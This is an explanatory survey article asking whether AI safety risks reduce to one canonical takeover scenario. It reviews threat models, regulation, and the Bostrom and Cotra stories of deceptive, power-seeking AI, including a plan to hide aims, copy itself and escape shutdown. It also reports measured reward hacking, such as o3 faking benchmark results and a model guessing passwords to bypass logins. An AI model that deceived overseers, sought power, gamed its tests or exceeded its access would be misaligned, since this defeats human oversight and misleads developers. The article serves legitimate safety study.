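# Whether technical AI safety risks can be reduced to one canonical scenario

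## Failures, threat models and what "one canonical scenario" could mean

Technical AI safety is the study of how AI systems come to behave in ways their designers did not intend, and how to prevent it. It covers everything from small faults, such as a program that cheats to earn a high test score, to the possibility that advanced systems contribute to human extinction. Researchers have described many kinds of failure, but public discussion tends to focus on one, in which a single powerful system has goals of its own, hides them from its makers, and eventually takes over. A canonical scenario is one that people use in this way to represent a whole class of risks. Whether any single scenario can represent them all matters in practice, because the choice affects what people study, test and regulate.

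The choice of threat scenarios can affect which capabilities a company tests. In *frontier safety frameworks*, AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that wrote threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome on its list, then worked out which capabilities would let someone carry them out. It is not obvious how a capability that appears in none of the scenarios would come to be tested. The review recommends that companies also publish the risk models they decided not to prioritize, which would at least let outsiders see what the companies left out.

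Lawmakers also choose scenarios. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to "catastrophic risk." According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes harm that builds up over years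 through thousands of small errors in systems people rely on, however large the total.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI starts from a wider list. According to a summary by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and write scenarios showing how each risk they identify could come about.

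### Failure, scenario, catastrophe

A failure is a fault in an AI system's behavior or in people's response to it. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

A failure can fall far short of a catastrophe. Suppose a hospital trains a purchasing system over several ordinary years, in which a full storeroom and well-supplied wards always go together. The system learns the goal of keeping the storeroom full. When a pandemic arrives, it still buys masks competently, but it fails by holding them back from the wards. If a nurse complains and a manager overrides the system, the disruption lasts only an afternoon. For a catastrophe, many hospitals would have to depend on the same system, the shortages would have to spread faster than staff could react, and the overrides would have to fail. Even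 then, most people would survive, and hospitals could go back to ordering masks by hand.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an initial failure, its spread, the collapse of protective barriers and the loss of any realistic way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not establish the whole path.

A threat model is an account of that path. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits it into a development model, which describes how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI then leads to existential catastrophe. His example of a risk model without a development model is the old picture of AI as a perfect maximizer of some quantity. Such an AI would seek power, survival and resources because they help with almost any plan, but the picture doesn't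 explain how anyone would build it, so nobody can judge how likely it is. The forecast that powerful AI will grow out of language models is plausible but lacks a risk model, and until someone explains how the harm happens, nobody knows what a solution should fix. Shah's own threat model, which the hospital example follows, has both halves. In it, neural networks develop general skills from training on diverse tasks. Then something about the world changes, and the system adapts and continues to have large effects but no longer does what people want.

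A scenario is one concrete sequence of events that fits a threat model. The hospital is one example, and a trading system in a currency crisis could be another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. It also notes that "threat modeling" in general risk management usually presupposes an adversary who intends harm. AI safety researchers apply the term to accidents as well.

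### How researchers divide the field

In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted the problems of technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET uses the same categories in its introductory briefs. There, specification concerns whether a system's behavior matches its designer's intentions, robustness concerns whether the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance concerns whether human operators can easily analyze and understand it.

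A specification failure occurs when the objective or feedback that designers give a system does not match what they want. Its best-known form is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the given objective in a way the designers did not intend.

A robustness failure occurs when a system behaves badly under attack or in conditions unlike those it was trained in. The hospital system is an example of one kind, goal misgeneralization, because it stayed competent in new conditions but pursued an unintended goal.

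A control failure occurs when people fail to notice, correct or stop what a system is doing. The extreme case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

Control was not one of the three headings in 2018. It is one in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced around a meeting in Singapore that May. The document has four main areas:

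- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and includes work on loss of control.
- Development is the building phase, in which researchers specify the behavior they want, design a system to match, and verify that it does.
- Control means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary.
- Societal resilience prepares institutions and infrastructure for the failures that get through. The 2026 edition made this a separate area after a year of growing misuse and malfunction.

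The 2026 list keeps the older categories. Specification comes first in the development phase, robustness appears in both design and testing, and assurance now means the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. But the list is organized by the work to be done, roughly in the order in which a developer and then a society would do it, rather than by problem as in 2018. One accident can therefore involve several areas. In a worse version of the hospital story, training instills the wrong goal, verification misses it, and the staff notice too late. There may be no single answer to which of these failures caused the shortage, and this complicates any attempt to trace all the risks to one source.

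### What "technical" leaves out

A technical failure starts from a fault in how people specify, train or supervise a system. Deliberate misuse, war and political choice fall outside this category because the system does what its operators want, though the harm may be just as great. Examples include a terrorist using a working model to design a pathogen, a government sending autonomous weapons to war, and a political decision to hand a public function to software that then performs it as promised. CSET also sets aside more closely related problems, such as how to fit an AI system into existing networks and how to train its operators.

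Misuse has become a subject of technical AI safety research, though it may not be a technical failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It proposes technical work on misuse as well as misalignment, with tools such as security, access restrictions and monitoring. The Singapore Consensus likewise includes research against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

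Richard Ngo goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something autonomously, and that after this instruction the two cases look much alike. Many of the remedies also overlap. Developers need similar systems to monitor users and models, and finding a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model resembles finding the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behavior. Ngo suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge within them.

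His discussion of biological weapons also shows how a badly chosen scenario can mislead. People usually imagine terrorists as the attackers, which makes openly released models look dangerous. If the attacker is a state, the conclusion may reverse, because the state will have capable AI anyway and open models might help the defenders.

Defining the risks narrowly favors the claim that one scenario can represent the rest. If the definition includes terrorism and war, a story about a deceptive machine plainly fails to cover everything. It is harder to tell whether that story covers the accidental failures that technical researchers study.

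### One cause, one outcome or one working representative

Researchers have no agreed list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several rival schemes. One divides the risks into misalignment, a single point of failure and overreliance; another into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs; and a third into decisive and accumulative catastrophes. Given this variety, anyone who reduces the risks to one scenario has to say in what respect they are the same. The variety does not itself refute such a reduction, since people can divide any subject into as many categories as they like.

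The claim could mean that all the failures have **a common cause**, a single defect whose removal would prevent them all. Good evidence would be a mechanism found in every kind of failure, together with a remedy that works across them. Failures that occur without the supposed cause would count against the claim, and such failures are already known for one candidate, flawed objectives. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system may learn an undesired goal even when its designers specified the correct one. A defender could propose a broader cause, perhaps that training never fully determines what a system learns. That may well be true, but the broader the cause, the closer it comes to restating that systems sometimes do what nobody wanted, which suggests no particular remedy.

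"One canonical scenario" could also mean that different failures lead to the same outcome. The usual candidate is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. Supporting this claim would require explaining why misdirected goals, breakdowns and gradual dependence all lead to takeover unless people intervene. One credible path to a different existential catastrophe would count against it.

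Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three such endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment. These can overlap, but none of them is simply a milder degree of another. A large and prosperous population could have permanently lost its say over the future, while a disaster with an enormous death toll could leave survivors able to rebuild. Let E stand for reaching any of the endpoints and C for a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI. Their accounting is then

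P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints given the catastrophe. This is ordinary probability theory, and they attach no numbers to it. The last term is the useful part. It holds cases such as a slow, permanent loss of human influence with no disaster along the way. Anyone who considers only a sudden and violent seizure of power has in effect set that term to zero. Stretching "takeover" to include every future in which people lose influence would bring those cases back in, though the word would then describe much less.

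Even if AI risks shared one outcome, they could reach it in different ways. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, identify five pathways to the death of all or almost all humans, all of which must be blocked for humanity to survive. Four involve intentional killing by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system, and the fifth involves no such intent.

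The most modest claim is that one scenario can be a **working representative**, meaning a good enough guide for some purpose even though causes and outcomes may differ. The purpose has to be stated, because a story that explains the danger well to newcomers may be a poor basis for designing safeguards. For decisions about whether to develop or deploy a model, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that the scenarios analysts pick must represent a sufficiently large part of the risk, since they cannot model every one. Its method selects a set of scenarios based on the actors involved, the historical record, the AI capabilities that matter most and the novelty of the threat.

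A broad threat model is also harder to use for research, because it gains coverage partly by leaving out detail that researchers need. In their *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's safety researchers compared published threat models by how well each helps people generate and prioritize alignment projects. They credited Joseph Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI with encapsulating many other threat models, but said this could be a weakness because specificity is important. They also found it hard to derive concrete research questions from an account with no development model.

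Nuclear engineers have long used representative scenarios. Touzet and colleagues describe one method of safety analysis that takes a few "design basis accidents," such as a major break in a coolant pipe, and checks whether the plant would withstand each one under pessimistic assumptions. Another method maps thousands of possible accident sequences and estimates their likelihood. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a cascade of interacting equipment failures and human errors, which the preset approach had struggled to predict. Regulators kept the preset accidents as a minimum standard for every plant and use the wider analysis alongside them. AI developers would get less from the same exercise, because they have no equivalent of the physical laws that let engineers calculate how a reactor will respond.

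A takeover scenario would be representative if it accounted for most of the probability of catastrophe, or if learning about it made people better at anticipating other failures. For safeguards, a more concrete test is whether a measure designed to catch a scheming system would also catch one that hoards masks. If such a measure missed a serious failure, that would count against basing safeguards on the takeover scenario, even if takeover remained the most likely single route to catastrophe.

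## The takeover scenario most often treated as canonical

The takeover story usually has five steps. A capable AI system acquires a goal that its designers did not intend. It realizes that it is in training and that people are judging it. It behaves well while they can correct it. Then it gains power, and finally uses that power to end people's control over the future.

The two best-known versions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) explained why a machine with almost any goal might seek power, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) built a full scenario on that argument. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) adapted the scenario to the kind of system that AI companies train on human feedback. Each step in the scenario rests on its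 own assumption, and some of these assumptions have much better support than others.

### An unintended goal

The first assumption is that the system plans to bring about particular outcomes, and that these differ from the ones its designers intended. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is his reply to the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish or wrong. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have an enormous amount of that skill and devote all of it to calculating digits of pi. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still be unable to grasp them.

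The thesis establishes only that an intelligent system with a bad goal is possible, not that training would produce one. The *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes Richard Ngo's argument that it would. Rewards match human preferences imperfectly, so a model rewarded for profit might learn to manipulate markets illegally, and one rewarded for approval might learn to play down its mistakes. Ngo expects the goals that training reinforces across many tasks to carry over best to new situations. These include honesty and obedience, but also sounding persuasive and gaining information, money and power. Supervisors can train the unwanted goals away only while they can spot them. DeepMind's reviewers liked the concrete examples but found no clear justification for the order in which Ngo expects these developments.

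### Good behavior under supervision

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to work as a remote scientist. Alex receives an image of a computer screen and produces keystrokes. It learns to predict text and video, then to imitate a person at the keyboard. It then practices a huge range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and receives rewards that depend heavily on human ratings.

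Cotra assumes that this method will eventually produce models able to advance science on their own. She also assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and makes only basic efforts at safety, which fix everyday problems such as prejudiced speech but don't specifically address takeover. She uses the race and the weak safety effort to work out what would happen without better precautions, not as predictions.

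In the next step Alex acquires *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and how people train and judge it. Cotra expects this because Alex would read about machine learning, work on machine learning problems, and receive constant feedback full of clues about what its raters know and like. Magma would probably teach it the basic facts anyway, to make it a better assistant. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. This is probably the least doubtful step, because a company that wants to automate AI research needs a system that understands AI research.

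The next step is much more contentious. Raters make mistakes, so on some tasks Alex will earn more reward by misleading them than by being honest. In Cotra's example, a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would score better by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. An AI system "plays the training game" when it does whatever earns reward, including looking safe, even when it knows its designers want something else.

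The obvious remedies leave Alex with an incentive to deceive. If Magma hires more careful raters, Alex gains by finding ways to mislead them, and if Magma stages situations that tempt Alex to cheat, Alex gains by working out which ones are staged. An honest strategy could at best match a deceptive one, and only if deception never increased Alex's reward during training.

Some researchers expect training to favor honesty because it is a simpler or more natural strategy to learn. Cotra and Evan Hubinger, whose argument also appears in the review, are unpersuaded. An aligned model and a deceptive one behave identically in training, so the result depends on which kind of model training finds more easily. Hubinger compares the possibilities to three Christians. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the Bible because he cares about following it, and Blaise Pascal behaves well to stay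 out of hell. Pascal represents the deceptive model, which Hubinger thinks training would find most easily. The model would already have rough goals of its own, and making these long-term would take a smaller change than perfecting them or replacing them with a reliable pointer to what the designers want. The DeepMind reviewers judged this argument "not very rigorous" and could not see why rough goals would become long-term ones.

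Misleading a rater is also very different from waiting for a chance to seize power. Cotra points out that employees, advertisers and politicians distort the truth for gain all the time, and that the same behavior from Alex in the laboratory would not threaten anyone's existence. She worries that whatever strategy produces the small deceptions could also produce catastrophic actions once Alex has real power. Examples of models that flatter or cheat therefore support the claim that training rewards deception, but are weaker evidence that a model has a long-term plan.

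### Why power helps with many different goals

The scenario relies mainly on *instrumental convergence*. In Bostrom's formulation, some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such aims. The first two are protecting itself and resisting changes to its goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists and still has that goal. The other three are increasing its intelligence, which would improve its decisions, developing better technology, which would let it do more with the resources it has, and acquiring more resources.

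Rohin Shah's threat model in the DeepMind review shows how this becomes dangerous. In it, a system generates possible plans, predicts their consequences, and carries out the one that leads to the most paperclips. One plan is to print a meaningless word forever, which yields no paperclips. Another is to order a million paperclips using the designer's bank account, after which the designer notices and switches the system off. A third is to do whatever people ask while secretly looking for security flaws, then copy itself to other data centers, make sure nobody can turn it off, and start manufacturing. The third plan would produce by far the most paperclips. The system could choose it without any hostility toward people, as long as its goal differed from theirs and more resources would always help achieve it. The review notes that the third plan is much more complicated than the others, so a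 system is less likely to consider it, though other dangerous plans may be simple to describe.

Even a modest goal might not be safe. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check the count repeatedly, if this had no downside for the agent and it had no better use for its time.

Bostrom also qualifies the thesis more heavily than most retellings suggest. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces rivals of similar strength. His clearest case for unlimited expansion is a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which is very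 different from a newly trained AI system.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He finds a bias toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and also toward leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. He does not find a general bias toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. This objection applies less to systems like Alex, whose goals would not be random. Magma trains Alex to carry out ambitious projects, which usually require money, computing power and freedom to act.

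### Two accounts of how the system wins

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes in four phases his scenario of how an AI could take power. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. At some point the AI contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and its intelligence explodes. It then makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes from its makers if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first to remove any opposition.

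Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI that began with one might use it to acquire the others, for example by using strong research skills to build itself better social skills.

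Bostrom supports the link between intelligence and power by pointing to humans, who came to dominate other animals after a fairly small improvement in their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no corresponding control over the mouse's world.

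Cotra's version depends less on one overwhelming intellect. The AI company, Magma, itself connects its model, Alex, to the internet and runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. The copies work much faster than human scientists, and their discoveries bring in money, better chips and more efficient software, which allow Magma to run still more copies. Magma's researchers are soon like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex according to crude signs such as rising profits.

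In those conditions, the strategy that served Alex in the laboratory leads it to seek control. If Alex's aim is reward, it can secure the most by taking permanent control of the rewards. If training has left it with some other aim, taking control would protect that too. If people caught and punished an early attempt, Cotra thinks this would probably teach Alex to be more patient and make later warning signs harder to see.

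This story is simplified, and Cotra does not consider it the most likely way for powerful AI to arrive. She expects slower progress, more division of labor between different models, and no clear line between training and deployment. She chose the simple version partly because it is easier to explain. She also chose it because in 2022 she saw a greater than 5% chance of AI powerful enough to transform science within ten years, and such an early arrival would make something like the Alex story more likely.

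The versions differ most in how the AI gets access to the world. Bostrom's AI may have to break out, whereas Magma releases Alex deliberately because it has passed every safety test. Cotra also describes the system's origins in much more detail, which gives researchers something definite to examine. The DeepMind reviewers praised that clarity but suggested that her training method might be unnecessary to the scenario, since any process that produced a competent and creative planner would pose a similar threat.

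### DeepMind's 2022 review

The same reviewers compared ten published threat models to find out how much they had in common, sorting them by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to existential catastrophe.

The two causes were specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The reviewers separated them by where the problem begins. In specification gaming, designers give bad feedback on the training data, meaning feedback that fails to reward exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would do. By this definition, one wrongly rewarded example among billions is technically enough. Goal misgeneralization shows up on inputs outside the training data. A threat model can involve both.

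The two paths to catastrophe were misaligned power-seeking and harm from complicated interactions between AI systems that society depends on and can't easily stop. A scenario didn't qualify for the second path just because it involved many AI systems, since the reviewers expected that in any realistic future.

| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming only | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization only |
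|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Interaction of multiple systems | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The group of five consists of the models of Cotra, Ngo, Shah, Joseph Carlsmith and Paul Christiano. Carlsmith's report also puts a probability on each step. Hubinger's and Nate Soares's models rely on goal misgeneralization alone, though the reviewers admitted that Soares's case was ambiguous. Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields and that the methods holding its goals in place will fail at the same moment.

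Michael Cohen and colleagues give the only model in which specification gaming alone leads to power-seeking. They describe an agent rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature. The agent can learn about the reward only through a thermometer, so it has two theories of what earns the reward, the temperature of the room or the number on the thermometer. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment, discover that the reward depends on the number, and tamper with the thermometer. If it planned far ahead, they argue, it would then try to stop anyone from interfering. The reviewers found the argument for this last step, where the catastrophe happens, brief and rather weak.

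Eight of the ten models involve misaligned power-seeking, which is good evidence that researchers had converged on a similar scenario. It is weaker evidence of how AI risk would actually arise, because the reviewers chose the most popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical, and popular accounts tend to influence one another. The reviewers also made a judgment call about one of the two multi-system models, Christiano's other story. His later comments suggest that he had power-seeking in mind there too, but they analyzed a version without it because that version differed most from the other models.

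The table gives little support for a common cause. The threat models attribute power-seeking to bad feedback, misgeneralized goals, or both, and the reviewers thought the five in the largest group would still hold if either cause were absent. Another guide to the same threat models, *cheat sheet of ai x risk*, argues that the sorting is inadequate because some of the technical causes need finer distinctions.

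The two empty cells are for multi-system catastrophes that involve goal misgeneralization, either alone or together with specification gaming. The reviewers described these as possible gaps in the literature and hoped someone would fill them. A candidate does not seem very hard to sketch. Thousands of hospitals, pharmacies and suppliers could all use purchasing systems like the one that hoards masks. In a pandemic the systems would compete for stock, and none of them would need a plan to gain power. As with the single hospital, a complete model would also have to include a reason why people couldn't override them.

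After the sorting, the group asked its members which threat model would most likely explain an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, leaving aside how likely such a catastrophe is. In their consensus model, developers reach very powerful AI with few fundamental innovations by scaling up the existing method, which trains a large general-purpose network and then adjusts it using human feedback. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both help produce a "misaligned consequentialist," a system that compares the outcomes of possible plans by a standard its designers did not intend. The system seeks power and hides its aims, so its developers fail to catch the problem. Its internal reasoning remains hard to inspect, and society responds inadequately to the warnings it gets. The group named Cotra's as the closest published model.

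One author has since written that they still endorse both the sorting and the consensus model, and use them in introductory talks. They remain unsure about the deceptive part, particularly whether AI systems that grow out of language models will become goal-directed enough for it, compared with other ways AI could cause harm. They would also add a later model by Soares, in which avoiding deception is hard to separate from being generally capable, and would probably place it in the cell that contains only the work of Cohen and colleagues.

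### Changing one part at a time

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala worries that concentrating on one scenario makes people overlook others. This focus also invites the fair criticism that the scenario contains too many specific details. Sotala breaks the scenario into parts and lists alternatives for each, which can be combined in many ways.

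| Part of the story | Classic takeover | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Decisive, enough for complete world domination | Major, enough to cause a global catastrophe |
| When the AI stops cooperating | At a high level of capability | At almost any level, depending on its situation |
| Source of capability | An intelligence explosion | Plentiful or faster hardware, a few dangerous skills, many systems advancing together, a gradual shift in power |
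| How the AI gains autonomy | It escapes | People release it, or confine it but follow its advice |
| Number of AIs | One | Several |

Comparisons of takeover scenarios often use a shorter list of three variables: speed, the number of systems, and alignment. Alignment here means which unintended goal the systems pursue and how they acquired it, which Sotala's table does not specify.

**Speed** affects why nobody prevents the takeover. In Bostrom's version, there is no time to react. If AI improves over many years instead, people see small accidents and have chances to respond, so the scenario needs a reason why they keep deploying dangerous systems. The usual reasons are profit, competition between companies or countries, and repairs that work well enough to create false confidence. AI could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Sotala points out that an AI with exceptional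 skill in biological warfare, hacking or manipulation could be a threat while remaining mediocre at everything else. How much skill it would need depends on how good the world's defenses are.

The number of AI systems can change how a scenario ends as well as how it unfolds. A single AI with no rivals can wait until it is almost certain to win. If there are several, each may lose its chance by waiting, so a system might act against people even when its own odds are poor. Sotala calls one result "the wars of the desperate AIs," in which many weak systems break away and do catastrophic damage, which he defines as ten million deaths or more, before people contain them. No AI takes over in this outcome. Several systems might also avoid fighting by dividing territory and resources between them. Slow progress does not guarantee several winners, because one system could gradually buy more hardware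 than its competitors and use it to pull ahead.

The origin of the unintended goal makes little difference to a fast takeover. A system that faithfully pursues a badly chosen objective and one that picked up an unrelated goal in training would both have reason to seize power, and nobody could stop either of them by the time their aims diverged. The origin matters more over a longer period. Systems trained to make the world look good to people must keep it looking good, and they may need to be very sophisticated before they can do that by controlling cameras and statistics. A system with an unrelated goal only has to stop people from regaining control, which it could probably do sooner.

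The AI also doesn't have to escape. People might release it to make money, to commit a crime, because they think it deserves freedom, or because they trust it. Sotala adds that someone close to death might release one out of desperation. An AI could even stay in its box and advise a large company. If its advice had never been wrong, no employee would want to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of Sotala's examples, Google makes increasingly questionable decisions on such an AI's advice, while code that nobody fully understands sabotages other AI projects.

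By definition, a takeover leaves the biggest decisions to AI systems with unwanted goals. Those systems must pursue their goals consistently enough for their plans to work, since a system that keeps changing direction may do great damage without ending up in charge. The outcome is an existential catastrophe only if people can't reverse it. Superintelligence, a sudden leap in ability, a single system and an escape are optional.

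Deception and power-seeking are harder to classify. They are nearly essential if people can still correct the AI and would do so if they understood its aims. They matter much less in what Sotala calls the gradual takeover, where companies and governments hand over one function after another because the systems are useful. People may know this is risky, but by then they depend on the systems too much to stop using them.

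## Specification failures: systems trained toward the wrong objective

Designers often can't measure what they want from an AI system, so they train it on something measurable that usually goes along with it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passed tests for working code. Specification failures arise because a system can often score better on the measure without getting better at what the designers want.

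### From intention to behavior

Suppose a company intends to train a model that writes working software. As a stand-in for that intention, it uses automated tests that run each program and check the output. During training, the model writes many programs, and each one that passes the tests gets a high score. An algorithm uses these scores as feedback, adjusting the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. After many adjustments, the model has a learned policy, a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations. The company's intention affects this policy only through the tests and the scores.

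The training objective can diverge from what developers intend at any of these steps. In one harmless case that Rogero describes, OpenAI wanted its chatbot to have more personality and built a scoring model to reward a "nerdy" style. The intention was fine, but the scoring model was a slightly wrong stand-in for it because it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbot learned to mention them, and the habit spread when OpenAI trained new models on some of its answers.

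A reasonable stand-in for the intended objective can also produce bad feedback on particular tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that a small fraction of the model's computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen but provided no password. Training therefore favored attempts that guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic then tested the model on computer-use tasks that had not shown this flaw in training, and it looked for a way past the login in every run. All the other Claude models tested did the same, so it is hard to tell how much of this behavior came from the flawed tasks.

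The last step, from feedback to policy, is the least visible. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts an attempt as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and less than 0.1 on the true objective. About 40 training steps before the model began to hack often, its answers to direct questions showed signs that it had absorbed the proxy. Stronger signs were followed by earlier and more frequent hacking. A developer who watches only for hacking may therefore notice the change late.

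For years the standard illustration of specification gaming was a program that, in a boat-racing game, drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that this program had no concept of a race. But when METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether one cheat it had planned followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

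### DeepMind's test for good feedback

DeepMind's 2022 review defines feedback on the training data as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. Feedback fails this test if it rewards a program that fakes its results or penalizes one that works without faking them.

Under this test, whether feedback is good depends on the model's outputs, regardless of its motives. Rewarding an excellent program is good feedback even if a scheming model wrote it to keep its makers' trust. Alex, the model in Ajeya Cotra's takeover story, would likewise receive good feedback whenever it behaved well for bad reasons.

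The reviewers' definition of specification gaming requires one bad data point in training, but they admitted that this data point may not have affected the system's behavior. Any very large training set probably contains a mistake somewhere, so almost every failure would count as specification gaming.

Suppose the hospital purchasing system that hoards masks was trained on a million records, one of which wrongly rewarded it for keeping supplies from a ward. DeepMind's test would then classify the hoarding as involving specification gaming, even if the system would still hoard after the designers deleted that record and retrained it. It would do so because full storerooms and well-supplied wards went together in all the other records. It is more useful to ask whether correcting the feedback would have changed the behavior. Otherwise, someone could correctly trace nearly every AI failure to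 bad feedback without knowing what to fix.

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers usually deal with specification gaming in language models by fixing the training data. This works only where someone can recognize the bad feedback. Probably no feedback could fully pass DeepMind's test, because whoever gives it sees only part of the world, and a capable enough system could make that part look right. In practice, designers need feedback that their current system can't manipulate, and they may need better feedback for the next one.

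### How a good stand-in goes bad

A stand-in can track the true objective well at first and then stop doing so as training continues. A small invented example shows how.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer tax questions and rewards it according to customer ratings. Each round of training makes the one change that raises the rating most, either making the assistant more accurate or making it sound more certain than it should. Training fixes the worst errors first, so successive improvements in accuracy add 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points to both the rating and the assistant's true value to customers. Each increase in false certainty adds 4 points to the rating but subtracts 3 from the true value, because customers act on wrong answers.

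| Round | Change | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Accuracy | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | Accuracy | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | False certainty | 25 | 18 |
| 5 | False certainty | 29 | 15 |
| 10 | False certainty | 49 | 0 |
| 11 | False certainty | 53 | −3 |

For the first three rounds, the rating tracks the true value perfectly. In round 4, improving accuracy again would add only 3 points to the rating, while false certainty would add 4, so training increases false certainty instead. From then on the rating rises as the true value falls, and by round 11 customers are worse off than before training. The company should have stopped after round 3, but it could not have learned this from the ratings.

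A partial fix would only delay the decline. If customers became more skeptical and false certainty earned 2 points instead of 4, training would improve accuracy once more before the true value began to fall, so the true value would peak at 24 instead of 21. To prevent the decline, the company would have to make false certainty earn nothing or lose points.

The decline in the tax example is realistic but not inevitable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked both the stand-in reward and the true reward while training small open models. Cheating began as the true reward leveled off in two of the models and as it dropped in two others.

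### Measured rates in frontier models

METR tested o3 on two collections of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in AI research engineering, it cheated more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench problem, it eventually cheated in every run. When METR asked for fast graphics-chip code, for instance, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

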